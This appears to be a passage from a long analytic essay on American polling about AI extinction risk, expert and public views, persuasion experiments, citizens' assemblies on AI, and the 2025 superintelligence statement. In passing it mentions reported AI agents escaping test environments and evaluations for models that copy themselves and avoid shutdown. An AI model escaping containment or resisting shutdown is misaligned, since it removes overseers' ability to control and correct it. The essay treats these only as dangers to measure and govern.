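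Neither question mentions catastrophe, and someone who dislikes customer-service chatbots could give a negative answer to both. In April 2023, YouGov, an online polling company, asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table below also includes later YouGov results (2023, 2026) and a survey with matching wording from MarketingProfs. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, the source for that survey, gives only the total.

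| Fieldwork | Americans surveyed | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

YouGov used the second poll in April 2023 to check the first, which had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. YouGov removed that prompt and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, but got the same total.

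Concern fell in 2024 and then recovered, rather than rising steadily as AI became more capable. Some groups' views may also have changed even though the total stayed stable. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

YouGov recruits people who sign up for its panel, while Pew and Gallup contact people at random. Roser left volunteer panels out of his comparison because they can give badly biased results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found only 3% when it asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. The levels in the table may therefore be wrong, especially for young people. The trend is more reliable if the bias has stayed about the same.

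### The polls of September and October 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, the month of Evan Hubinger's warning, after a summer of news about AI agents escaping their test environments. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

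The 73% total is far above YouGov's 45% in the spring, but concern probably did not grow by 28 percentage points in six months. People are more readily concerned that something *could potentially threaten* survival than that it *will cause* the end of the human race. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Some of the difference may reflect the summer's events, but Quinnipiac had no earlier result for this question, so nobody can say how much.

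Other September polls suggest that these fears were common, including a mid-month poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Similarly, 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

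Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned respondents more, and 52% said people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% were therefore probably thinking of terrorists, criminals or governments, a fear that has little to do with Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

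The 64% is not evidence that alarm surged over the summer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI was moving too fast in February, and another 16% were not sure. Among people with an opinion, the share was about 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in the later one. The questions were not identical, so this does not show that concern fell either.

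People may also object to how fast AI is developing for reasons unrelated to extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, although he also mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films.

In November, Roser compared five 2026 surveys that used random samples, conducted by Pew, Gallup, Ipsos, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Quinnipiac (its March poll). In each, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Pew found 52% negative and 9% positive, a wider gap than Quinnipiac's 55% to 34%, partly because 37% of Pew's respondents chose the middle option. When Ipsos offered extreme answers, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". The comparison is good evidence that Americans are generally negative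 about AI, but the only question about human survival was a separate one Quinnipiac asked in September, which Roser also cites.

### Thinking it possible, worrying and putting it first

Someone can believe that AI might end humanity and not worry about it, or worry more about food prices. The table shows how much the answers depend on what pollsters ask. It includes results from a 2025 YouGov poll and a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument.

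| What respondents said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI is impossible | 10% | YouGov, April 2023 |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity | 44% | YouGov, April 2023 |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, May–June 2026 |
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | YouGov, March–April 2026 |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | YouGov, August 2025 |
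| AI is one of the two most important political issues | 6% | The Argument, May–June 2026 |

The 44% and 27% are answers to different questions, so they do not show that fewer people now expect extinction.

The public ranks AI below several other possible causes of extinction. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine causes, and AI came fifth. Two thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons and the same share about world war, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. When YouGov (2025) let 1,128 people choose up to three most likely causes, AI was fifth again, chosen by 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war.

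Answers about concern are also a poor substitute for estimates of risk. In the 2023 poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 46% were concerned about AI causing it. Extinction by AI can't be more likely than extinction from all causes combined, but a specific danger is easier to imagine. A quarter were also concerned about extinction by alien invasion.

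Few voters who expect AI to cause human extinction treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, and that 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% of all voters who did both, or one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among the other voters, about one in 18 ranked AI in their top two. Rounding makes these fractions uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters treated AI as a leading issue.

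Indifference is only one explanation for this. Jain and a colleague suggest that a danger remains theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Jain compares this to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, which hurt Republicans more than expected from earlier polls. Some voters may expect extinction only in the distant future. Others may think they can't prevent it, like Theusch, who said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In the Associated Press poll, about 40% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, so they had little reason to vote on the issue even if they cared about it.

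### How the public differs from experts

In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States many of the same questions. It found the experts through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences, and published the comparison in April 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public.

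Experts and the public agreed much more about regulation. Among the experts, 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as did 58% of the public. In addition, 57% of the experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives.

The experts' optimism could come from knowing more about AI, but self-selection and financial interests could also explain it. Many members of the public lack firm opinions. Eileen Yam, who leads Pew's research on science and society, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that on some questions around a fifth of people say they are not sure.

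A single scale from concern to excitement can also fail to identify people who expect both great benefits and great harm. Bao and colleagues instead sorted scientists and members of the public into profiles by their attitudes to AI. Scientists were more likely than the public to have a positive or ambivalent profile. An ambivalent scientist might fear AI as much as a worried member of the public but also expect more good from it.

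Experts look much more optimistic than the public in Pew's surveys, but they do not always see less danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, experts thought a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 was much more likely than the public did. In the University College London survey, researchers and the British public agreed more about AI's harms than about its benefits. Experts and the public therefore seem to disagree more about AI's benefits than about its dangers.

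### Whether knowledge reduces worry

In most of the available comparisons, people who know more about AI or use it more are more worried that it will cause human extinction. If a lack of knowledge explained this worry, as some AI researchers say it explains the public's attitudes, the pattern should be reversed. In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs reports, 36% of all respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

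Having worked in the technology industry makes little difference to how concerned people are. In a more recent YouGov survey, 43% of people who had worked in the industry and 41% of all Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would cause the end of the human race.

None of these comparisons measures knowledge directly, and age could explain much of the pattern. In 2025, 30% of adults under 30 told YouGov they understood the issues surrounding AI a great deal, compared with 3% of those aged 65 and over. In 2023, young adults were also twice as likely as the oldest group to fear extinction by AI. So the people who claimed to know most would be younger than average and more worried even if knowledge had no effect on worry. To separate the effects of age and knowledge, pollsters would have to compare people of the same age, and preferably test what they know.

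As with the researchers, worry could lead people to learn about AI, rather than learning about AI making them worried. Careless answers could also explain the link, since someone who agrees with everything would seem to be both a frequent user and very worried. However, frequent users and people who never used AI were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not just more worried about everything.

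Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. But rich and poor countries also differ in jobs, news media and general optimism, and the people who worry in a country may not be the ones who use AI. Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. Gallup found that the share of Americans who said they were at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, but Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found almost no change in how much people felt they knew between April 2025 and March 2026.

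Differences in opinion by education give some support to the researchers' view. In spring 2026, 42% of college graduates told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be positive, compared with 25% of people without a degree. But people don't learn about neural networks by getting a history degree, and graduates may be more optimistic because they earn more or expect AI to help them at work.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were typically more willing to use AI, apparently because it seemed magical to them. Differences in how much people feared AI's effect on humanity did not explain the result. The study measured willingness to use AI, not views on extinction risk, but it is evidence against the idea that learning about AI generally makes people like it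 more.

Ignorance can also make people worry too little. In the 2026 YouGov poll, 39% thought AI was worse than professionals at scientific research, and 33% thought it still would be in ten years. The most disputed warnings concern systems that outperform people, so people who underestimate AI's abilities have less reason to take those warnings seriously.

Politics seems to have a clearer effect than knowledge. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The two groups probably listened to different politicians and news outlets, at a time when a Republican president was resisting calls for a slowdown. Democrats are unlikely to have learned much more about AI than Republicans did between 2023 and 2026.

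The idea that people worry about AI because they don't understand it therefore fits the polls on extinction poorly. Lack of understanding somewhat better explains why the public expects fewer benefits than experts do, though experts' interests could explain that too. The polls don't show that the public's worry is well founded, because people who know a little more than their neighbours may still know far too little to judge the risk.

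### How far arguments move people

Researchers can learn more about what changes people's opinions by asking for those opinions before and after giving them new information. AI Impacts tried this with about 570 people across four small polls. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument, and then estimated it again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the participants as members of the American public but does not say how they were recruited.

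In the first poll, each argument for AI risk came with counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged, although many of those who lowered them called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

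The reversal suggests that counterarguments matter at least as much as arguments, but the evidence is weak. AI Impacts compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people within one poll to see the counterarguments or not. In the main poll, 20% and 15% correspond to about 100 and 75 people, and chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in 20.

One of the 11 arguments was a decoy about how AI might contribute substantially to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the arguments that raised their estimates least. If an irrelevant passage can seem as persuasive as a real argument for AI risk, people's ratings are a poor measure of an argument's quality. The answer format also affected people's estimates, as it had in Karger's experiment with percentages and odds. They gave substantially lower estimates when they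 chose from buttons, which included options for less than 1% and for 1% to 5%.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One reader of the results offered a good explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but the median participant had started at 11%, and anyone above 5% who deferred to the experts would have lowered their estimate. The argument may therefore have reassured people who were already more worried than the experts.

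A live event moved people further. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised several objections, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares surveys that 89 people, about half the audience, completed before and after. On average, they put the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after.

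| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event. Newcomers therefore did not start out especially frightened or complacent, but they were the easiest to persuade and gained the most confidence in their answers. The experts' 20% is only two people, so it does not show that experts found the case unconvincing.

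The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so its estimate of about 50% is not evidence of what the public thinks. The study also had no comparison group, and some people may have given higher answers because they felt the speaker wanted them to. One of the study's two authors was the speaker, who would like such talks to work. A fairer test would randomly assign newcomers to hear either Soares or a well-prepared sceptic. If each group moved towards its speaker's view, the Harvard result would show how easily newcomers change their minds, not that learning about AI risk makes people worry.

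People's views on policy may be harder to change than their estimates of the risk. In 2023 YouGov randomly gave people different versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included critics' objections. Some people may support a pause whatever their exact estimate, like the sceptic in the 2023 forecasting study who wanted the same policy response at a 1% risk as at 25%.

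## The argument that the public should decide what risk is acceptable

People who agree about the probability of an AI catastrophe can still want opposite policies, because whether to take a risk also depends on how they value what they could gain and lose. Specialists know more than others about AI, but they have no special authority over values. People who would bear a risk have a claim to help decide whether to take it, and everyone would bear the risk of an AI catastrophe. Anyone who accepts these premises has reason to conclude that the public, or institutions that answer to it, should decide how much AI risk is acceptable.

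The argument does not require the public to be good at estimating probabilities. It could succeed even if every voter deferred to specialists on how likely a catastrophe is.

### Two people who agree on 1%

Suppose two members of a parliament both think that building superintelligent AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 99% chance of bringing great benefits, such as cures for most diseases. Let the benefits be worth 1, the present situation 0 and the catastrophe −L. The expected value of going ahead is then

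0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × L

which is positive only if L is below 99. The first member thinks mainly of people alive today, many of whom will die of diseases that AI might cure. She considers the catastrophe 50 times as bad as the benefits are good, gets 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, and votes to go ahead. The second member also counts the generations who would never be born. He sets L at 1,000, gets 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and votes against.

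No experiment on an AI model could show which of them has the right value for L. But better evidence about the probability could still lead them to vote the same way. She would go ahead if the risk were below 1/51 (about 2%), and he would if it were below 1/1,001 (about 0.1%). If specialists convinced them that the risk was 5%, both would vote no, and at 0.01% both would vote yes. They would disagree at any risk between 0.1% and 2%, however good the forecast. A third member might reject the whole calculation, arguing that nobody may risk other people's lives without their agreement.

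Martin Delaney faced a similar choice on a smaller scale. An experimental drug cured him of a disease but damaged the nerves in his feet, and the side effects ended the trial. Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* reports that Delaney thought this a fair trade-off. He later became an AIDS activist and wanted patients, not doctors, to judge which risks were worth taking. A doctor could have told him how often the drug damaged nerves, but he was not making a medical error if he preferred that damage to the disease.

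The premise about specialists' authority is therefore plausible, though philosophers might object that they study values professionally. Carlsmith thought a permanent loss of human power would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe, and most of the superforecasters did not. A philosopher might help some of these people decide by showing them that their values were inconsistent, but that would not entitle the philosopher to decide for them.

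The premise about consent is more difficult. Delaney risked only his own health, whereas nobody can accept or refuse the risk of human extinction just for themselves. If everyone who bore a risk could veto it, one refusal would stop AI development and the construction of most roads and power stations. A veto would also harm people, including patients who died waiting for a cure. The premise is more plausible if it means that people should have a fair say in a collective decision. Even then, a national vote gives no say to foreigners or future generations, who would bear the same risk. Technology leaders often say that "we" must decide AI's future, as the political theorist Hélène Landemore observes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, but specifying who "we" are is much harder.

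### Whether lay people add knowledge

A different argument for involving the public is that lay people know things specialists don't. If they do, leaving them out makes risk estimates worse, regardless of who has the right to decide. Two well-known studies give this argument some support.

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Scientists at first expected no effects. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area. Scientists said the ban would last three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. Restrictions across the United Kingdom affected more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the total, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when the sociologist Brian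 Wynne published *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), for which he interviewed farmers there.

The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium remains available to plant roots, so the sheep kept eating it. The farmers knew no more than anyone else about the chemistry of caesium, so they did not discover this mistake, but they did know about sheep. When scientists tested whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce the contamination, they fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley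 grass, which one farmer said would become "a desert in days".

The farmers were less reliable about where the caesium came from. Many blamed Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex, partly because the authorities had been secretive about a fire there in 1957. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes clearly pointed to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half came from Chernobyl and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right to doubt the official account, but the admission did not confirm some farmers' belief that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers had carried the contamination to the hills. The farmers' distrust came from the authorities' record of secrecy and failed predictions, which is the kind of evidence Goldman recommends to novices.

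Collins and Evans re-examine Wynne's study and distinguish expertise from political rights. On their view, the farmers contributed to the science because they were uncertified experts on hill sheep, not because they were members of the public. A Londoner who ate lamb had as much right as a farmer to say how much radioactivity in food was acceptable, but could not have improved the bentonite trial. Wynne also reports that some ecologists said they had known the contamination would last and had told the government at the time. If so, officials failed partly because they listened to the wrong specialists.

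The AIDS activists had to acquire much of their expertise. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how American activists became credible participants in medical research and changed how researchers worked. Joubert's summary of the article, which has the same title, says that they helped to reform government-run clinical trials. They learned the language of the field, so they are closer to Collins among the physicists than to a typical voter. Epstein calls their case an unusual instance of lay participation. The activists also had direct experience of the disease and the treatments, so they had something to teach researchers.

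Nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe, but some people outside AI research know things relevant to parts of the warning. Nurses may notice that colleagues have stopped checking a system's answers, and engineers who run a power grid know what would fail if its software did. This is evidence about how society would respond to early failures, one of the less technical parts of an AI risk claim. It is a good reason to consult nurses and grid engineers, but not to expect a random voter to improve the estimate, whereas the argument from values applies to that voter too.

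### AI exceptionalism

Critics use the term "AI exceptionalism" for the view that AI is so much more complex than other subjects that ordinary citizens cannot usefully debate what to do about it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, came close to this view in 2023 when he said that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. The critics argue that citizens need competence rather than deep expertise. Voters have debated nuclear power for decades without being able to design a reactor, and knowing how to program is little help in deciding whether a city should use AI to watch its residents.

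Some choices that look technical also depend on values. A developer of software that selects job applicants might have to choose between giving equally qualified people an equal chance and selecting the same proportion of applicants from each group. Mathematics can show when these goals conflict, but choosing between them requires a judgment about fairness. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) concedes that nobody can completely separate political questions from technical ones. It recommends public deliberation mainly for the political ones.

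The criticism of AI exceptionalism is convincing for decisions about AI whose effects people roughly understand. The risk of catastrophe is harder for voters to judge, because specialists' estimates range from below 1% to above 99%, and a few weeks of study would not enable voters to choose between them. AI may therefore be exceptional in how little its specialists agree about the worst outcome. But this disagreement also weakens the case for leaving the decision to specialists.

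### How citizens' assemblies have dealt with AI

Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of how people judge policies. Most people who answer them have not studied the subject. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members partly by lot, so that the group resembles the wider population. Members hear from and question experts, discuss the subject in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 worldwide.

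Two of them dealt with AI in general. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) presents the results of a Belgian panel in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) draws on two political scientists' observations of the same panel. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, describes a panel in French-speaking Switzerland.

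| | Belgium, February–April 2024 | Switzerland, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Belgian foreign ministry | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva |
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Time | Three weekends | Two weekends |
| Who briefed them | More than 40 experts, largely from research, consulting and business | Speakers including an EPFL professor, a speaker from the organisation CH++ and two members of parliament |
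| Result | Nine "key messages" | 20 proposals |
| Change in attitude | Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 | Members reported a more favourable view of AI |

The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by lot, adjusting each person's chances so that the group resembled the population in age, sex, education and political views. People with degrees were more likely to volunteer, and the adjustment reduced their share from 49% of the volunteers to 38% of the assembly.

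On the first day, the members heard a professor explain how AI works and what resources it needs, then talked to the politicians about regulation and data security. On the second day, they heard and questioned more experts and identified eight groups of issues. They reduced these to five on the third day, and wrote and voted on their proposals on the fourth. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for human-made work, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

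In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the 20 proposals deals directly with that danger, although the members call for limits on autonomous decisions by AI systems in their introductory message. The Belgian panel's nine headings do not mention catastrophe either, but in one the panel asks for a "human in the loop". Neither group tested the argument from values on its most important question, because neither had to say how large a risk of catastrophe it would accept.

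Neither had much visible effect on policy. The EPFL AI Center offered the proposals as a basis for future debate, and its report names no authority that had agreed to act on them. The Belgian organisers asked for a general vision instead of recommendations because they feared technical advice would soon be out of date. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the consultancy that ran the panel, says the organisers shared its conclusions with European institutions. But the EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023, two months before the panel first met.

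Assemblies may have more influence when a government has a specific decision to make. Snohomish County in Washington State asked 40 randomly selected residents how its offices should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can carry out these recommendations itself, but no county could decide whether anyone builds superintelligent AI.

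### Who briefs the members

Lay members depend on the people who brief them, and Petit and Oleart argue that the Belgian organisers took advantage of this. They call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning it gave a false impression of public support for policies already shaped by technology companies. The organisers' reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, but the experts did not include critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organisers worried that members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" this.

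That change makes the panel's figures hard to interpret. Members' average agreement that AI worried them fell from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5. They may have learned that some of their fears were mistaken, or responded to a more favourable set of speakers. The Swiss assembly has a similar problem. A professor from the AI centre that organised it gave the introductory talk, and the members later proposed lasting funding for AI research, for example to EPFL. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject may not notice which arguments they haven't heard.

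Petit and Oleart exaggerate when they suggest that the Belgian members simply repeated existing policy. They say that calls for private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships dominated the panel's economic ideas. But in its report, the panel also suggests a robot tax and says that monopolies in AI development give too much power to a few companies. Members could evidently reach some conclusions that the technology companies would dislike.

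Organisers could let opposing sides of the debate choose equal numbers of speakers. They could also draw two assemblies from the same population, brief them differently and see whether they reach the same conclusions. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 254 participants with control groups. This helps to show whether taking part changes people's opinions, but not whether different speakers would have changed them in another direction. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, cites earlier evidence that this kind of exercise can make people more optimistic about AI, whereas Soares's audience at Harvard became more worried. These results concern different people and questions, but they are a reason to take the choice of speakers seriously.

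### Ignorance, speed and secrecy

A common objection to public control is that most voters know too little about AI. Briefing an assembly partly answers this, because its members learn enough to discover what they don't know. One Belgian member abstained on a key message because he felt unable to contribute much to the debate, and others said they lacked the information to say much about the economy. But the briefing reaches only a few dozen people. Petit and Oleart cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who objects that everyone else must then defer blindly to the members, and that empowering a few people hardly ever empowers the many.

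Lafont's objection is strong if an assembly's decision is final, but weaker if the assembly advises voters before they decide in a referendum, as in Ireland, where an assembly considered abortion before the 2018 vote. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended an assembly on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. A referendum would restore the public's say, but it would return the decision to the uninformed voters whom the assembly was meant to help.

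Assemblies are also slow. The Belgian panel met over about eight weeks, long enough for a company to release a new model. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, replies that assemblies should say how much risk society is prepared to bear, which does not normally require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. An assembly could set limits in advance and leave officials to apply them quickly.

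A public limit on risk works only if officials can tell when a company has crossed it. A rule against any model with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe could not be enforced, because nobody can measure that chance. A rule to halt development if a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown would be easier to enforce, since evaluators can test for those abilities. But an assembly would need specialists to tell it which abilities were dangerous, so even a limit based on the public's values would depend partly on technical judgement.

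AI companies keep much of the evidence secret. METR could not show outsiders the material it found most informative about Anthropic, so an assembly that met in public could not have seen it either. Its members could examine such evidence if they promised to keep it confidential, as jurors sometimes do, but other citizens would then have to trust them. Citizens would not need the evidence, however, to say what level of risk they would accept.

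Secrecy is also part of the case for involving the public. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, complains that small groups decide "behind closed doors" how AI systems behave. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, makes a similar point about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access to their systems, but the companies themselves define the risk thresholds the evaluators use. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and governments. It could give the thresholds more legitimacy, but it would have no power to enforce them without governments' agreement.

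### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are pursuing the technology without broad public consent.

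More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as a signatory. The signatories agree on little else, so the list is evidence that the demand appeals across political divisions. Most of them are not AI specialists, which weakens the list as evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, but not as an objection to a risk that others would impose on them.

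Under the two conditions, scientists would judge whether the technology is safe and the public would judge whether to have it. But what counts as "safely" is partly a value judgement. Suppose scientists all agreed that superintelligence had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first member of parliament in the earlier example would call that safe enough, and the second would not. If the scientists declared it safe, they would be settling a question that, according to the argument from values, the public should decide. It would be better for scientists to agree on how large the risk could be, and for the public then to decide whether that was low enough.

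The scientific condition would also be hard to meet. The statement does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree, and researchers have disagreed about the danger for decades. A minority large enough to prevent a broad consensus could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely. Some signatories would welcome that. One stresses in Asia Times that the statement does not call for a temporary pause like the one campaigners proposed in 2023.

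"Strong public buy-in" is just as vague. The statement does not specify which countries' citizens must agree or how to measure their support, and poll results on AI vary widely with the wording of the questions. Voters might also support superintelligence only because scientists had called it safe, in which case their support would be no further evidence of safety. It could still matter as consent to the remaining risk, if they had been told how large that risk was.

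The statement also requires strong public support for lifting the prohibition but not for imposing it. The signatories could defend this difference by saying that people can end a ban but cannot reverse extinction. But the delay is also irreversible for a patient who dies before AI finds a cure. The two members of parliament disagreed on this kind of choice, between that patient's life and a small risk to everyone. The signatories have made it in advance by requiring strong support only for going ahead.

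## How technology industry leaders have framed the disagreement

Technology executives and investors influence how quickly companies build AI, and they have argued publicly about its dangers since at least 2017. They often talk more about each other than about AI, claiming that an opponent knows too little, has a hidden motive or has no right to decide for everyone else. Such claims can help an outsider choose whom to trust, but only if the speaker would apply the same standard to allies.

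### Who knows enough about AI

In July 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), disagreed in a live broadcast on 23 July. He said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called it "pretty irresponsible" (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*). Two days later Musk wrote on Twitter: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

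Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that Zuckerberg called people who fear AI irresponsible, but the longer quotation in Vanian's article shows Zuckerberg was criticising the spreading of doomsday scenarios. That criticism assumes the warnings are wrong, because warning people about a real danger isn't irresponsible.

Musk called Zuckerberg's understanding "limited" but gave no example of anything he had misunderstood. When another user asked Musk to set out strong arguments in a blog post, he replied that a film on the subject was coming soon. Neither man was an AI researcher, though both employed many, so if "limited" meant unable to do the research, it applied to Musk as well. Zuckerberg's next post mentioned a Facebook paper that had just won an award at a computer vision conference. Vanian reads this as a hint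 that Zuckerberg knew more than Musk allowed. But the award was better evidence of what his employees knew, and computer vision has little to do with whether a superintelligent system would be dangerous.

Some researchers took Zuckerberg's side. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor, told Wired that many researchers had tried to educate Musk about the real and imaginary dangers of AI without making "a dent". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, told TechCrunch that month that the people who called AI an existential threat, such as Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, did not work in AI themselves. People who worked in the field, he added, knew how hard it was to get anything to work well enough to sell.

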